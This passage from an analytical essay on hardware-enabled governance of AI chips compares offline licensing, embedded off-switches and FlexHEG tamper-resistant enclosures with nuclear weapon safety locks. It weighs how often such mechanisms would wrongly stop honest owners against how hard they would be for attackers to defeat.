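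Mello estimated that adding all the most modern features to the whole 1990 stockpile would have taken dozens of nuclear tests and tens of billions of dollars. Kidder thought 10 to 20 tests would be enough for the much smaller job of replacing the remaining Minuteman and Trident warheads. In 1993 John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that adding insensitive explosive to one Trident warhead would cost more than $3 billion and would not be worth it. Treaties and retirements soon removed many of the weapons that had worried the panel.

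Changing how the military handled weapons was cheaper and faster. At the end of 1990, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney banned crews from loading one type of nuclear missile onto alert bombers in peacetime. The Navy began attaching Trident warheads only after the missile was in its launch tube, so that an accident during loading could not set off the warheads. In 1991, the United States took nuclear weapons off alert bombers altogether.

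These measures reduced the number of accidents rather than the risk in each one. Kidder found that 84% of nuclear weapon accidents had involved aircraft. Eliminating those would have cut the expected number of accidental detonations about sixfold, if all accidents were equally dangerous. But bombers would take longer to respond to a surprise attack. That delay was easier to accept as the Cold War was ending than in 1961, when the Air Force kept bombers in the air to protect them from such an attack.

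### Accidents and adversaries

A one-in-a-million limit makes sense for accidents because fires and crashes don't adapt to the weapon's design. Engineers can burn, crush and drop parts to find weaknesses, then fix them. A person, however, can learn the unique signal, find equipment that sends it, or cut through the barrier at a convenient place. An intruder can also keep the weapon cool so that the weak link never fails. For someone with the right knowledge and enough time, the probability of opening a strong link could be close to one.

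The Polaris A-3 missile had a weakness of this kind. Metal shields protected its launch circuits, but a safety review found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with them and launch a missile. The National Security Archive reports that the Navy had to spend millions of dollars changing equipment and procedures across the fleet. William Stevens, a safety manager at Sandia, worried that the military's manuals and training were thorough enough to teach a disloyal person how to defeat a weapon's protection. He recommended making the manuals less detailed and giving fewer people access to them, although the same information helped honest crews avoid mistakes.

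Sandia therefore tested coded locks differently from strong links, by asking skilled people to defeat them. The switch for the first PALs made a noise as it operated, and its designers feared that the sound might reveal the code. Specialists at the National Security Agency spent about two weeks trying to pick a prototype and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the division that had developed the switch, kept experimenting and found a way to pick it.

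## Chips that stop without a licence

A crew unlocks a nuclear weapon once, usually shortly before using it. An AI chip that needs an operating licence has to pass a similar check every few days or weeks, because each licence permits only a limited amount of computation. If the chip uses up that amount before a new licence arrives, it stops. Researchers call this offline licensing, since the chip can check a licence without a live connection to the issuer.

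CNAS and RAND proposed offline licensing for AI chips in January 2024. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the tools for a worldwide pause on the largest training runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand, a milder scheme already on sale, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. If such a licence fails, the customer loses only those functions, whereas a licence for an AI chip would control the whole chip and would have to work even against an owner trying to get round it.

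### From request to halt

Petrie, whose embedded off-switches would put thousands of small locking circuits on each chip, describes how one of them would get and use a licence:

1. The circuit generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The chip's owner passes this number to the authority that issues licences.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number with its private key, which it keeps secret.
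3. The circuit checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot make them.
4. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The one-time number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice, because each licence works for only one number. The number has 128 random bits, and Petrie estimates the chance of a repeat at about 1 in 10²⁵ even after 36 trillion licences. He leaves open who the authority should be. It could be a national regulator or a group of countries that have signed an agreement.

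Petrie rejects letting chips run freely until the authority sends a "stop" signal, because the signal may never arrive. A smuggler can keep chips in an unknown place, behind shielding and off the internet, and they would carry on computing. If the chips need a licence from the authority to run, cutting the connection doesn't help the smuggler. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

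If communications break down, chips that run until they receive a stop signal will all keep running, including those that should stop, while chips that need licences will all eventually stop, including those that should run. Britain's policy for its missile submarines is the opposite of licensing, since a commander who has lost all contact with the government may open the prime minister's letter.

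### From firmware to thousands of circuits

An earlier design needed no new hardware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed having a chip's firmware check the licences, so that a manufacturer could add the system to chips it had already sold. He thought a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. His first objective, that the system should be unobtrusive for owners with approval, was close to "always". His second, that it should make the chips as hard as possible for everyone else to use, was close to "never".

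In the firmware design, a licence is a small signed file that names one chip, permits a set number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work) and has its own serial number. The chip accepts a licence only if the licence's serial number is higher than that of any it has used before. Petrie's example permits 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days.

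The firmware is a single point of failure. Chips can reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature or is older than a stored minimum version. But if one signed release has a flaw, an owner can exploit it indefinitely by never installing the next release. Petrie also accepted that physical attacks could defeat the design, though he expected them to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

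The embedded off-switches, which Petrie proposed in September 2025, replace this single check with thousands. A security block might add numbers, or send data left or right according to the first digit of its address. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. An attacker could try to rewire the blocks with a focused ion beam, which can edit circuits. At an hour per edit, rewiring 10,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips would take one machine more than 11,000 years. The attacker might instead look for a way to compute that avoids the blocks, so he wants auditors to check that every path through the chip passes through several of them.

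| | Firmware design (2024) | Embedded off-switches (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the licence | Firmware, on existing chips | Thousands of circuits, on new chips |
| Protection against reuse | Rising serial number | Random one-time number for each block |
| What the allowance counts | Clock cycles | Operations |
| Where the authority's public key is | In firmware that the maker can update | Wired into the circuit |
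| Time to deploy | About a year | Several years |

The firmware design is easier on an honest owner who loses contact with the authority, because a chip can store several licences in advance. But a dishonest owner can also hoard licences before a crackdown. Petrie proposes that each chip prove it has used its old licences before the authority issues more.

In both designs a chip loses its unused allowance when the power goes off. This hinders a thief, who has to unplug the chips to move them, but also a data centre recovering from a power cut. A chip with stored licences could restart by itself, but blocks that rely on random numbers would all have to generate new ones and wait for the authority to sign them. If the power cut had also damaged the network, they would have to wait until someone repaired it.

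The firmware design has another safeguard that could stop an honest owner's chip. To detect tampering, the chip would compare several measurements of how much work it had done. If they disagreed, it would take drastic action, such as throwing away the rest of its licence. One faulty meter could therefore shut down a chip that nobody had tampered with.

### How long a licence should last

O'Gara and colleagues list the size of a licence as an open question. A long licence gives the owner time to deal with an outage, but it also lets a chip keep running after the authority has decided it should stop.

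A cluster of 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

| Allowance left when contact ends | Computation the cluster can still complete |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The left column gives both the longest outage an honest owner can survive and the time a dishonest owner can keep using the chips after a revocation. With a monthly licence, the cluster could complete a training run about five times the estimated size of GPT-4's after the authority had withdrawn its permission. A daily licence would cut the size of that run by a factor of 30, but a day-long outage would shut the cluster down.

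The timing of renewals matters too. If owners renew at the last moment, and 100,000 monthly licences expire at times spread evenly over 30 days, one expires every 26 seconds. A break in contact would then stop the first chip within a minute, even though each licence lasts a month. If the chips instead renew daily and always keep at least a week's allowance in reserve, they can run for a week without contact and for at most eight days after a revocation. The reserve that protects honest owners during an outage therefore also gives a dishonest owner enough time to perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a revocation.

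Shorter licences also mean more renewals that could go wrong. If one renewal in a million fails, 100,000 chips that renew daily have about 37 failures a year, compared with about one if they renew monthly. A reserve gives the owner time to try again, though this won't help if every attempt fails for the same reason.

Existing hardware may also limit how short licences can be. Petrie's firmware design could record used licences in fuses on the chip that an owner cannot reset. But he thought current chips might have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If a chip has 100 and works for five years, its licences have to last 18 days on average. With 30 fuses, they have to last two months.

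The embedded design avoids this limit by using random numbers, but the authority must sign many more licences. If a million chips have 10,000 blocks each and every block renews twice a day, the authority has to sign about 230,000 licences a second. Each chip must also send its numbers out of the data centre, about 10 kilobytes at a time by Petrie's estimate. He expects this to worry operators who isolate their data centres from outside networks to prevent leaks. Their concern would be reasonable, because encrypted secrets look just like random numbers.

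### When 10,000 blocks all have to work

The blocks resist attack because a chip needs all of them, or nearly all, to compute correctly. The same requirement makes the chip less reliable. If chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, 99% of the chips work. If the chance is one in 100,000, 90% work, and if it is one in 10,000, 37% work.

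Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate use. He expects chip makers to manage this risk as they do for the many other ready-made circuits on a chip. That seems reasonable for manufacturing defects, because a factory can test each chip and discard the bad ones before anyone depends on them. This approach is less reassuring for faults that develop over years of use or for a design error that every block shares, and the W47's corroded safing device had both problems.

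Chip makers often deal with defects by building in spare parts, but spares can also help an attacker. The table compares three ways of building the chip, again using illustrative numbers. In this example, each block has a one-in-100,000 chance of being faulty, and an attacker's attempt to open a block succeeds 99.9% of the time and otherwise ruins the block.

| Arrangement | Honest owners' chips that work | Attacker's chance of opening a chip |
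|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 blocks must work | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 100 regions of 100 blocks; the chip can run without any two regions | 99.985% | 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 pairs of blocks; either block in a pair is enough | 99.9999% | 99% |

Pairing the blocks almost eliminates faulty chips but also destroys the protection, because an attacker who ruins one block can try its partner. Dividing the chip into regions works much better, reducing the share of unusable chips from about 10% to 0.015% while an attacker still ruins more than 300 chips for each one opened. The regions weaken "never" considerably, but an attacker who needed 10,000 working chips would have to buy more than three million.

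### One stopped chip can halt a training run

In synchronous training, the usual method for large runs, a chip that stops makes all the others wait. Ordinary breakdowns already make this a serious problem. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its largest model at the time, reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, so the rate was about one interruption per 51,000 chip-hours. Hardware faults, confirmed or suspected, caused about 78% of them. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, give a slightly shorter interval of 2.78 hours for Meta's run, which matches the total of 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned.

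The time between stops falls as the number of chips rises. At the Llama 3 rate, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, in line with an estimate cited in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Network cables alone could cause this many stops. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that if each link between a chip and the network lasted five years on average, a job of that size would have its first failure within half an hour.

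In recent results, the share of time a job spends on useful work depends heavily on its size. Wan and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance kept a three-month job on 9,600 chips productive for up to 97% of the time. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) report that a job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day and spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training. With 100,000 chips, they put the interval between failures at 18 minutes. Restarting took 10 of those minutes, so the chips did useful work only 44% of the time.

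Locks that wrongly stopped chips would add to these interruptions. The next table shows how often this would happen at two illustrative error rates.

| Chips in the job | One wrong stop per 50,000 chip-hours | One wrong stop per million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Every 2 days | Every 6 weeks |
| 16,384 | Every 3 hours | Every 2½ days |
| 100,000 | Every 30 minutes | Every 10 hours |

A lock that wrongly stops chips once per million chip-hours would stop a single chip about once in 114 years. On Meta's 100,000 chips, that rate would reduce useful time only from 44% to about 43%. At one wrong stop per 100,000 chip-hours, or once in 11 years for a single chip, useful time would fall to 28%.

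Salpekar and colleagues found a way to limit the time lost to ordinary faults, and it would work for faulty locks too. They divide the chips into groups of several thousand, called replicas, which train on different parts of the data. When a chip fails, only its own replica restarts, and the others continue. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the delay after each failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time to 80%. The worse of the two locks would then reduce useful time by about 5 percentage points instead of 17. But the same method would also help a forbidden run continue. If the authority withheld licences from the chips in one replica, the other replicas could carry on, so it would have to stop chips in every replica.

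A stop is also more disruptive if nobody knows what caused it. Under Petrie's firmware design, a chip without a licence sends an error message requesting one. A faulty security block might instead corrupt a calculation or leave the job hanging without warning. Faults like these already take a long time to trace. Over three months, ByteDance's monitoring system identified 38,236 failures with clear error messages and 5,948 without. Engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one of the unclear failures by hand. At Meta, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from only seven machines, and some investigations lasted several days.

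O'Gara and colleagues mention a gentler option, in which a chip with an expired licence slows down instead of stopping. This would suit a company that runs a chatbot, whose users would only wait longer for answers. It would help less with synchronous training, because a single slow chip can hold back thousands of others, as Meta found with Llama 3. Another option is a baseline ruleset, which would let a chip keep running a minimum set of computations.

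If every licence in a cluster expired at the same moment, the sudden drop in power demand could also affect the electricity grid. When tens of thousands of Meta's chips paused or restarted together, their power demand could change instantly by tens of megawatts, enough to strain the grid.

### Lost keys, cut networks and expired certificates

A licensing system can also stop working chips whose owners are entitled to use them. Petrie considers an attacker who destroys all copies of the authority's private key. Nobody could then sign another licence, and every chip that depended on the key would become permanently useless. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, inside hardware built to protect keys.

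Backups reduce the risk of losing the key but increase the risk of theft. If each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a year and a 0.1% chance of being stolen, keeping a single copy leaves a 1% risk that all the chips will stop for good. With five independent copies, that risk falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that someone steals at least one rises to 0.5%. A thief could sign unlimited licences. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage if a key is lost or stolen, much as separate codes for groups of weapons did in Europe. He would also require several parties to cooperate before anyone could use a key.

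A cut network is less serious if someone can repair it before the licences run out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days and emergency routes such as satellite links. If those routes fail, a courier could carry the numbers and licences on a storage device. This sounds practical for a few large data centres, but it would be much harder if a disaster cut off thousands of sites at once.

An expired certificate can have the same effect without any attack or accident. A certificate is a signed file that authenticates a computer or a piece of software until a stated date. At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to the British mobile network O2. The software failed, affecting all of O2's 25 million direct customers. The outage lasted almost 23 hours, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the British regulator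 Ofcom. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traced disturbances in several countries to an expired certificate in two versions of the software.

O2's incident team was at work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours because the cause was so unusual. O2 then restored its services in stages so that returning traffic would not overload the network. A licensing authority coming back from an outage might face a similar rush, with every chip requesting a licence at once.

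Ericsson had written the certificate directly into the software and had not told O2 that this was a risk. O2's tests were not designed to find such an error, and Ofcom concluded that the company had taken all appropriate steps. So even a careful operator may not know that a supplier's product contains an expiry date. The case gives a realistic length for an outage, though it doesn't show how often licensing systems would fail. If 100,000 chips had daily licences that expired at times spread evenly over the day, with none in reserve, an outage of that length would stop about 95% of the chips. With three days of licences in reserve, none would stop.

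### Keys that nobody can change

O2 and Ericsson could replace the faulty software, but in Petrie's embedded design, the public key used to check licences is part of the chip's circuitry, and nobody can change it after manufacture. He chose this to prevent anyone from installing a different key, by accident or on purpose. The key doesn't need to be secret, so an attacker who scans the chip learns nothing useful.

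The drawback is that nobody can repair the chip if someone learns to forge the authority's signature. The authority could not stop the forger by withholding licences, because the forger could make their own. The only remedy would be to replace the chips. Petrie notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and make, and even longer to replace existing hardware.

This risk became more concrete in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but both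 brought forward the switch to the newer methods in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but would not name the algorithms.

The companies did not name the algorithms either, so their statement is not evidence that any particular chip lock is broken. It does show that people can rely on a method for years before anyone finds a weakness in it, and may then want to replace it within months. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency urged operators to change over faster and to build in agility, the ability to switch algorithms. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility*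 (2026) gives similar advice, but operators cannot switch algorithms on a chip that has its key wired in.

Choosing a newer algorithm would not fully solve the problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No working system depended on HAWK, but a manufacturer that had wired it into a generation of chips could not have removed it.

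The firmware design is easier to repair, because the manufacturer can send out an update with a new key and a new algorithm. However, a thief or disloyal employee with the manufacturer's signing key can send out an update too. An owner who benefits from forged licences has no reason to install the manufacturer's update. The authority would normally put pressure on such an owner by refusing further licences, but this doesn't work if the owner can forge them.

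Petrie's mix of block designs, some of them resistant to quantum computers, would make licences for the embedded design harder to forge, because a forger would have to break every method. But the authority would also have to supply a valid licence of every kind. If there are four kinds and each is available 99.9% of the time, all four are available 99.6% of the time, so the chip would lack a complete set about four times as often as it would lack a single required licence.

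One of Petrie's variants uses no cryptography. The authority and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and a licence must contain the 50 that the block specifies. Each licence therefore reveals part of the secret. Petrie assumes monthly licences and about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most half of the bits. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 of the 50. With a one-second delay after each attempt, trying every combination would take about a year.

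This estimate depends on the chip rarely losing power, because every restart uses up another licence. A chip restarted once a week would need about 260 licences in five years. An attacker who had seen them all would know nearly three-quarters of the secret and would typically have to guess only about 14 bits, which would take less than five hours. An honest owner with an unreliable power supply would therefore weaken the lock just by requesting the licences needed to keep the chip working.

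A compromise would be to wire in several public keys for different algorithms and add a fuse that permanently retires any key whose algorithm is broken. The chip could then keep working after a few algorithms were broken, without accepting new keys from outside. But the command to retire a key would also need a signature, and anyone who could forge that signature could retire every key and permanently disable the chip.

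## A processor that enforces rules on the chip

An operating licence lets a chip run or makes it stop, whatever the chip is computing. With a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a second processor beside the AI chip would check the chip's work and block only what a set of rules forbids. A sealed case would protect both. Petrie, who designed the licensing schemes, set out the idea with Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for the British research agency ARIA.

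Dalrymple's original idea was more ambitious. Every chip would enforce rules that several governments had agreed on, with no software bugs and perfect protection against tampering, so nobody would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The four researchers concluded that at least the first versions could not achieve this. A chip cannot observe whether its user means harm. Nobody could justifiably trust a new enclosure to be flawless, so inspectors would have to visit, which requires a register of chips and their owners. The revised proposal therefore includes weaker versions, such as a device that can report on a chip's work but not stop it.

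### The guarantee processor on the data path

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call the second processor a guarantee processor. They prefer to put it on the data path, so that everything entering or leaving the enclosure must pass through it, an arrangement they call an interlock. One chip's work reveals little by itself, since it is mostly multiplying tables of numbers whether the job is permitted or forbidden. The traffic between chips, however, shows how they combine their work.

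The interlock can also control that traffic through encryption:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the permitted recipients, or asks an outside authority for them.
3. It creates a random session key and sends it, encrypted, to those recipients only.
4. It encrypts everything its chip sends with the session key.

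A chip outside the declared group cannot read the data, so it cannot join the job. This is enough to enforce a limit on cluster size. Other rules, such as a cap on total training computation, require the device to count or classify the work, which is harder.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between H100 chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of a chip's capacity, and that encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%. They think the network card is the most practical place for the interlock. The card already handles the slower connection, and a data centre can replace it without redesigning the AI chip.

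Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that the published literature has not addressed how much passing all of a chip's traffic through it would slow the chip. The encryption estimates cover only part of that slowdown. If each guarantee processor failed once in 50 years on average, these failures would add about 12% to the rate of interruptions Meta reported for its Llama 3 training run.

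Rival blocs that distrust each other's hardware could each supply a guarantee processor for the same chip, and the chip would lock down if the two processors disagreed. A hidden flaw in one processor would not be enough to let someone break a rule. But a fault in either processor, or sabotage by either supplier, would stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne also mention a version with three processors and a two-out-of-three vote, which would tolerate one bad processor.

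### How rare is an infrequent false positive?

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals, including both halves of the always-never dilemma. The device should withstand hacking and physical attack (the "never" half). It should also rarely give false positives when detecting tampering and checking rules, and do little harm to the hardware's reliability (the "always" half).

They do not put a number on "infrequent", but they guess how much extra cost developers would accept: 1 or 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. For a rough estimate, suppose that every false tamper alarm destroys a chip and that chips serve for five years. If false alarms may add 1% to costs, each enclosure can have one about every 500 years. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then lose 200 chips a year, or about four a week. At 5%, each enclosure could have one false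 alarm a century, and the cluster would lose 1,000 chips a year.

Losses on this scale would barely slow a training run. Two hundred false alarms a year would stop the cluster once every 44 hours, while ordinary faults already stop a job of that size about every half hour. The main harm would be lost hardware, because a false tamper alarm may disable a chip permanently, whereas a chip halted by a faulty licence check can work again an hour later.

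### Wiping the keys or destroying the chip

The walls of the enclosure might contain a mesh of fine wire whose electrical resistance changes when a drill cuts it. Other sensors would detect radiation, lasers, voltage glitches and rapid temperature changes. A battery would keep them running if someone unplugged the chip.

The milder response to an alarm is to erase the device's secrets, including the private key it uses to sign claims about its work. The chip can then no longer prove anything to an inspector or exchange data with protected chips. An intruder might still link several such chips together and compute with them. If the lock has to prevent that, it must permanently disable the chip before the intruder can bypass the guarantee processor.

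Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable a chip. A charged capacitor could send a destructive surge through it. A high voltage could permanently connect thousands of tiny "antifuses", leaving the chip's circuits in an unusable arrangement. A more experimental method is to use a small pulse of current to ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface. The capacitor could be added to existing designs, but the antifuses have to be part of the chip from the start.

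*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise an enemy who broke into the network might destroy a country's AI chips all at once. The Kirkpatrick committee considered destruct devices for missiles, which carried a similar risk.

Accidental destruction is harder to rule out. A nuclear weapon's weak link also ruins the device on purpose, but its designers could choose a material that melts well above any normal temperature. An enclosure has a narrower margin, because ordinary events in a data centre, such as technicians moving equipment or a cooling pump failing, can resemble an attack.

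If the response depended on one sensor, an attacker could concentrate on disabling it, so Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response. A false alarm from any one of them could then destroy the chip. If an enclosure has 20 sensors and each gives a false alarm once in 10,000 years on average, the enclosure has one every 500 years. Requiring two sensors to agree would eliminate nearly all false alarms with unrelated causes, but an intrusion that only one sensor detected would not trigger the response.

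Many false alarms would share a cause. When a cooling system fails, every chip in the hall heats up quickly, and a badly chosen temperature limit could destroy thousands of them within minutes. A saboteur could cause this by attacking the cooling, without breaking any cryptography.

Designers face a similar choice with the battery. If the device treats a flat battery as tampering, a chip left too long in a warehouse destroys itself. If it does not, a thief can wait for the battery to run down before opening the case. A physically unclonable function avoids this problem because it needs no battery. It derives a secret key from measurements of tiny irregularities in the enclosure, so damage to the enclosure changes the measurements and the key is lost. But generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to respond to some attacks. Losing the key also disables the chip only if the key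 protects something the chip needs, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that one rogue employee could leak a copy of that firmware, which would unlock every stolen chip.

Inspectors cannot test whether tampering disables the chips meant for customers, because the test destroys the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes taking a random sample, perhaps one finished device in 1,000, and checking, among other things, that tampering disables the sampled devices. To show with 95% confidence that the mechanism fails less than 1% of the time, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 chips without a single failure.

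### One chip in the case, or seventy-two

An enclosure could surround one chip, a tray of chips or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are faster to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, and Petrie and Aarne note that the enclosure could even be the whole data centre. But a larger enclosure contains more parts that can break, and each repair requires opening the seal. An intruder who gets through it also reaches more chips. The table assumes that 5% of chips need a repair each year.

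| Chips in the enclosure | Chance that at least one needs repair within a year | Chips that one false alarm can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 8 | 34% | 8 |
| 72 (one large Nvidia rack) | 98% | 72 |

If large and small enclosures have the same rate of false alarms, a data centre loses the same number of chips on average with either, but large enclosures lose them in larger batches. In practice, a rack has a larger surface to monitor than a smaller enclosure and probably more sensors, so its rate of false alarms would be higher.

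The manufacturer could avoid repairs by sealing in spare chips. But if 5% of chips failed each year, about 22 of the 72 chips in a rack would have to be spares to give the rack a 95% chance of lasting five years at its rated size. That would add far more than the 20% extra cost that Petrie and Aarne expect developers to accept even with strong political support. If only 1% failed each year, seven spares would be enough. Spares are easier to use in a rack whose chips all connect to central switches than in Google's grid-like networks, where a dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

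The alternative is to let authorised technicians open and reseal the case. Sandia Corporation faced the same problem with routine maintenance of nuclear weapons.

### Seals that record a breach

A tamper-evident enclosure has a seal, perhaps with a camera trained on it, that an intruder cannot open without leaving a trace. The enclosure doesn't respond to the intrusion. Inspectors who monitor nuclear material already use such seals.

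| Protection | After a real intrusion | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | The chip works until an inspector finds the breach | The owner has to explain a damaged seal |
| Erasing the keys | The chip may compute but cannot prove what it did | The owner needs new keys, if the system allows it |
| Permanent disablement | The chip is useless to the intruder | The owner has lost a working chip |

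Seals do much less harm to honest owners, and they can be effective against large-scale cheating. If an owner had secretly opened 10,000 of 100,000 chips, inspectors who checked 29 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one opened chip, though they would also have to recognise the damage. Petrie and Aarne report that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doing so across much of a data centre without anyone noticing would probably be difficult.

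A seal reveals tampering only when inspectors next visit. If they came every 90 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP between visits, about fifteen times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. A seal also deters only an owner who fears discovery. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider it enough to verify what chips have done, but not to restrain a government that might openly abandon its commitments. For that case they want an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it.

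Ansari argues that hardware for an international agreement should aim for tamper evidence backed by inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material, rather than absolute protection. In 2024, CNAS also called tamper-evident chips a promising and relatively feasible next step. Tamper evidence seems the better starting point, because the false-alarm rates of the destructive enclosures are unknown and a damaged seal leads only to an investigation. But it means giving up, for now, on a chip that prevents violations by itself.

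### How many governments should have to sign?

Sastry and colleagues discussed multiparty control over starting training runs. The same kind of control could cover updates to the guarantee processor's rules. The parties would be governments, and the chip might accept an update signed by only some of them.

Suppose five governments share the power to permit large training runs. Each is available to sign a legitimate request 95% of the time and wrongly willing to sign a forbidden one 1% of the time. If they act independently, the chances that a legitimate request is approved and that a forbidden one is approved both depend on how many signatures the chip requires.

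| Signatures required, out of five | Legitimate runs that go ahead | Forbidden runs that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 99.997% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 97.7% | about 1 in 20 million |
| 5 | 77% | 1 in 10 billion |

One government acting alone would fail to approve 5% of legitimate runs and would let through 1% of forbidden ones. With three signatures, both kinds of failure are much rarer.

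But governments do not decide independently, because they have allies and read the same intelligence reports. If three of the five belong to a bloc that always votes together, a three-signature rule gives the same results as one government, 95% and 1%, because the other two can neither reach three signatures on their own nor stop the bloc from doing so. Even if only two always vote together, the chance of a wrong approval rises about thirtyfold, to 1 in 3,400. Shared mistakes do as much damage. If one forbidden request in 1,000 comes with false evidence that convinces every government, at least one in 1,000 goes ahead, however many signatures the chip requires.

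Refusals are not independent either. A government that is able to sign may refuse in order to extract a concession, and it is most likely to do so when others are refusing too. Aarne and Petrie consider three major powers, a majority of which must agree to keep the chips running. Any two could hold the system "hostage" and make demands of the third.

Unanimity can also favour either demand, depending on what the governments are signing. If all of them must approve a training run, the most cautious government can block it, so forbidden runs are rare. But if a new restriction needs everyone's approval, the government most tolerant of risk can block that, and chips keep running under the old rules. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on a veto over the rules, since otherwise the others could slow down a type of chip that only that state uses. For operating licences, they suggest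 that a signature from any one of several major states might be enough, so that disabling a chip would require all of them to agree. The first row of the table shows this single-signature rule, with 4.9% wrong approvals.

Updates would also expire, perhaps after three months, because an owner who liked the old rules could otherwise ignore the new ones. If negotiations over the next update broke down, every chip would lock at about the same time. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of governments extend the current rules. But if one signature were enough for an extension, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the looser rules for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures would make this harder but raise the risk of a lockout.

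According to Ansari, no one has built a prototype for approving training runs this way. One open problem is what the chip should do when a signatory doesn't answer.

### What a chip may always run

A baseline ruleset would make an expired update less serious. It is a short, permanent list of computations that the chip will run even without a valid update or licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares it to a bill of rights. Even in a serious dispute between the governments, the owner could still run these computations, which preserves part of the "always" side of the dilemma.

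The list could include any work on a cluster that is too small to be dangerous and whose outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger one. It could also include specific jobs that an authority has signed as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. If authorities approved most popular models this way, chips that serve the public could run on the baseline permanently, and owners would need a licence only to develop new models. A dispute over licences would then interrupt research but not the software that hospitals use.

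Nobody can reliably correct the baseline later. Governments can force an update to the ordinary rules by letting the old ones expire, but the baseline is what remains after everything has expired. An owner who finds a flaw in it can refuse all updates until the ordinary rules expire, and the chip will then run on the flawed baseline indefinitely.

A flaw in the limit on outside connections could let an owner do far more computation than the baseline is meant to allow. Suppose the baseline permits clusters of up to 64 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. One such cluster would need about 124 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but an owner who got around the limit and joined 1,000 of them together could do it in about 45 days. Permanent approval of a model carries a similar risk, because people may discover how it can be misused only after its release.

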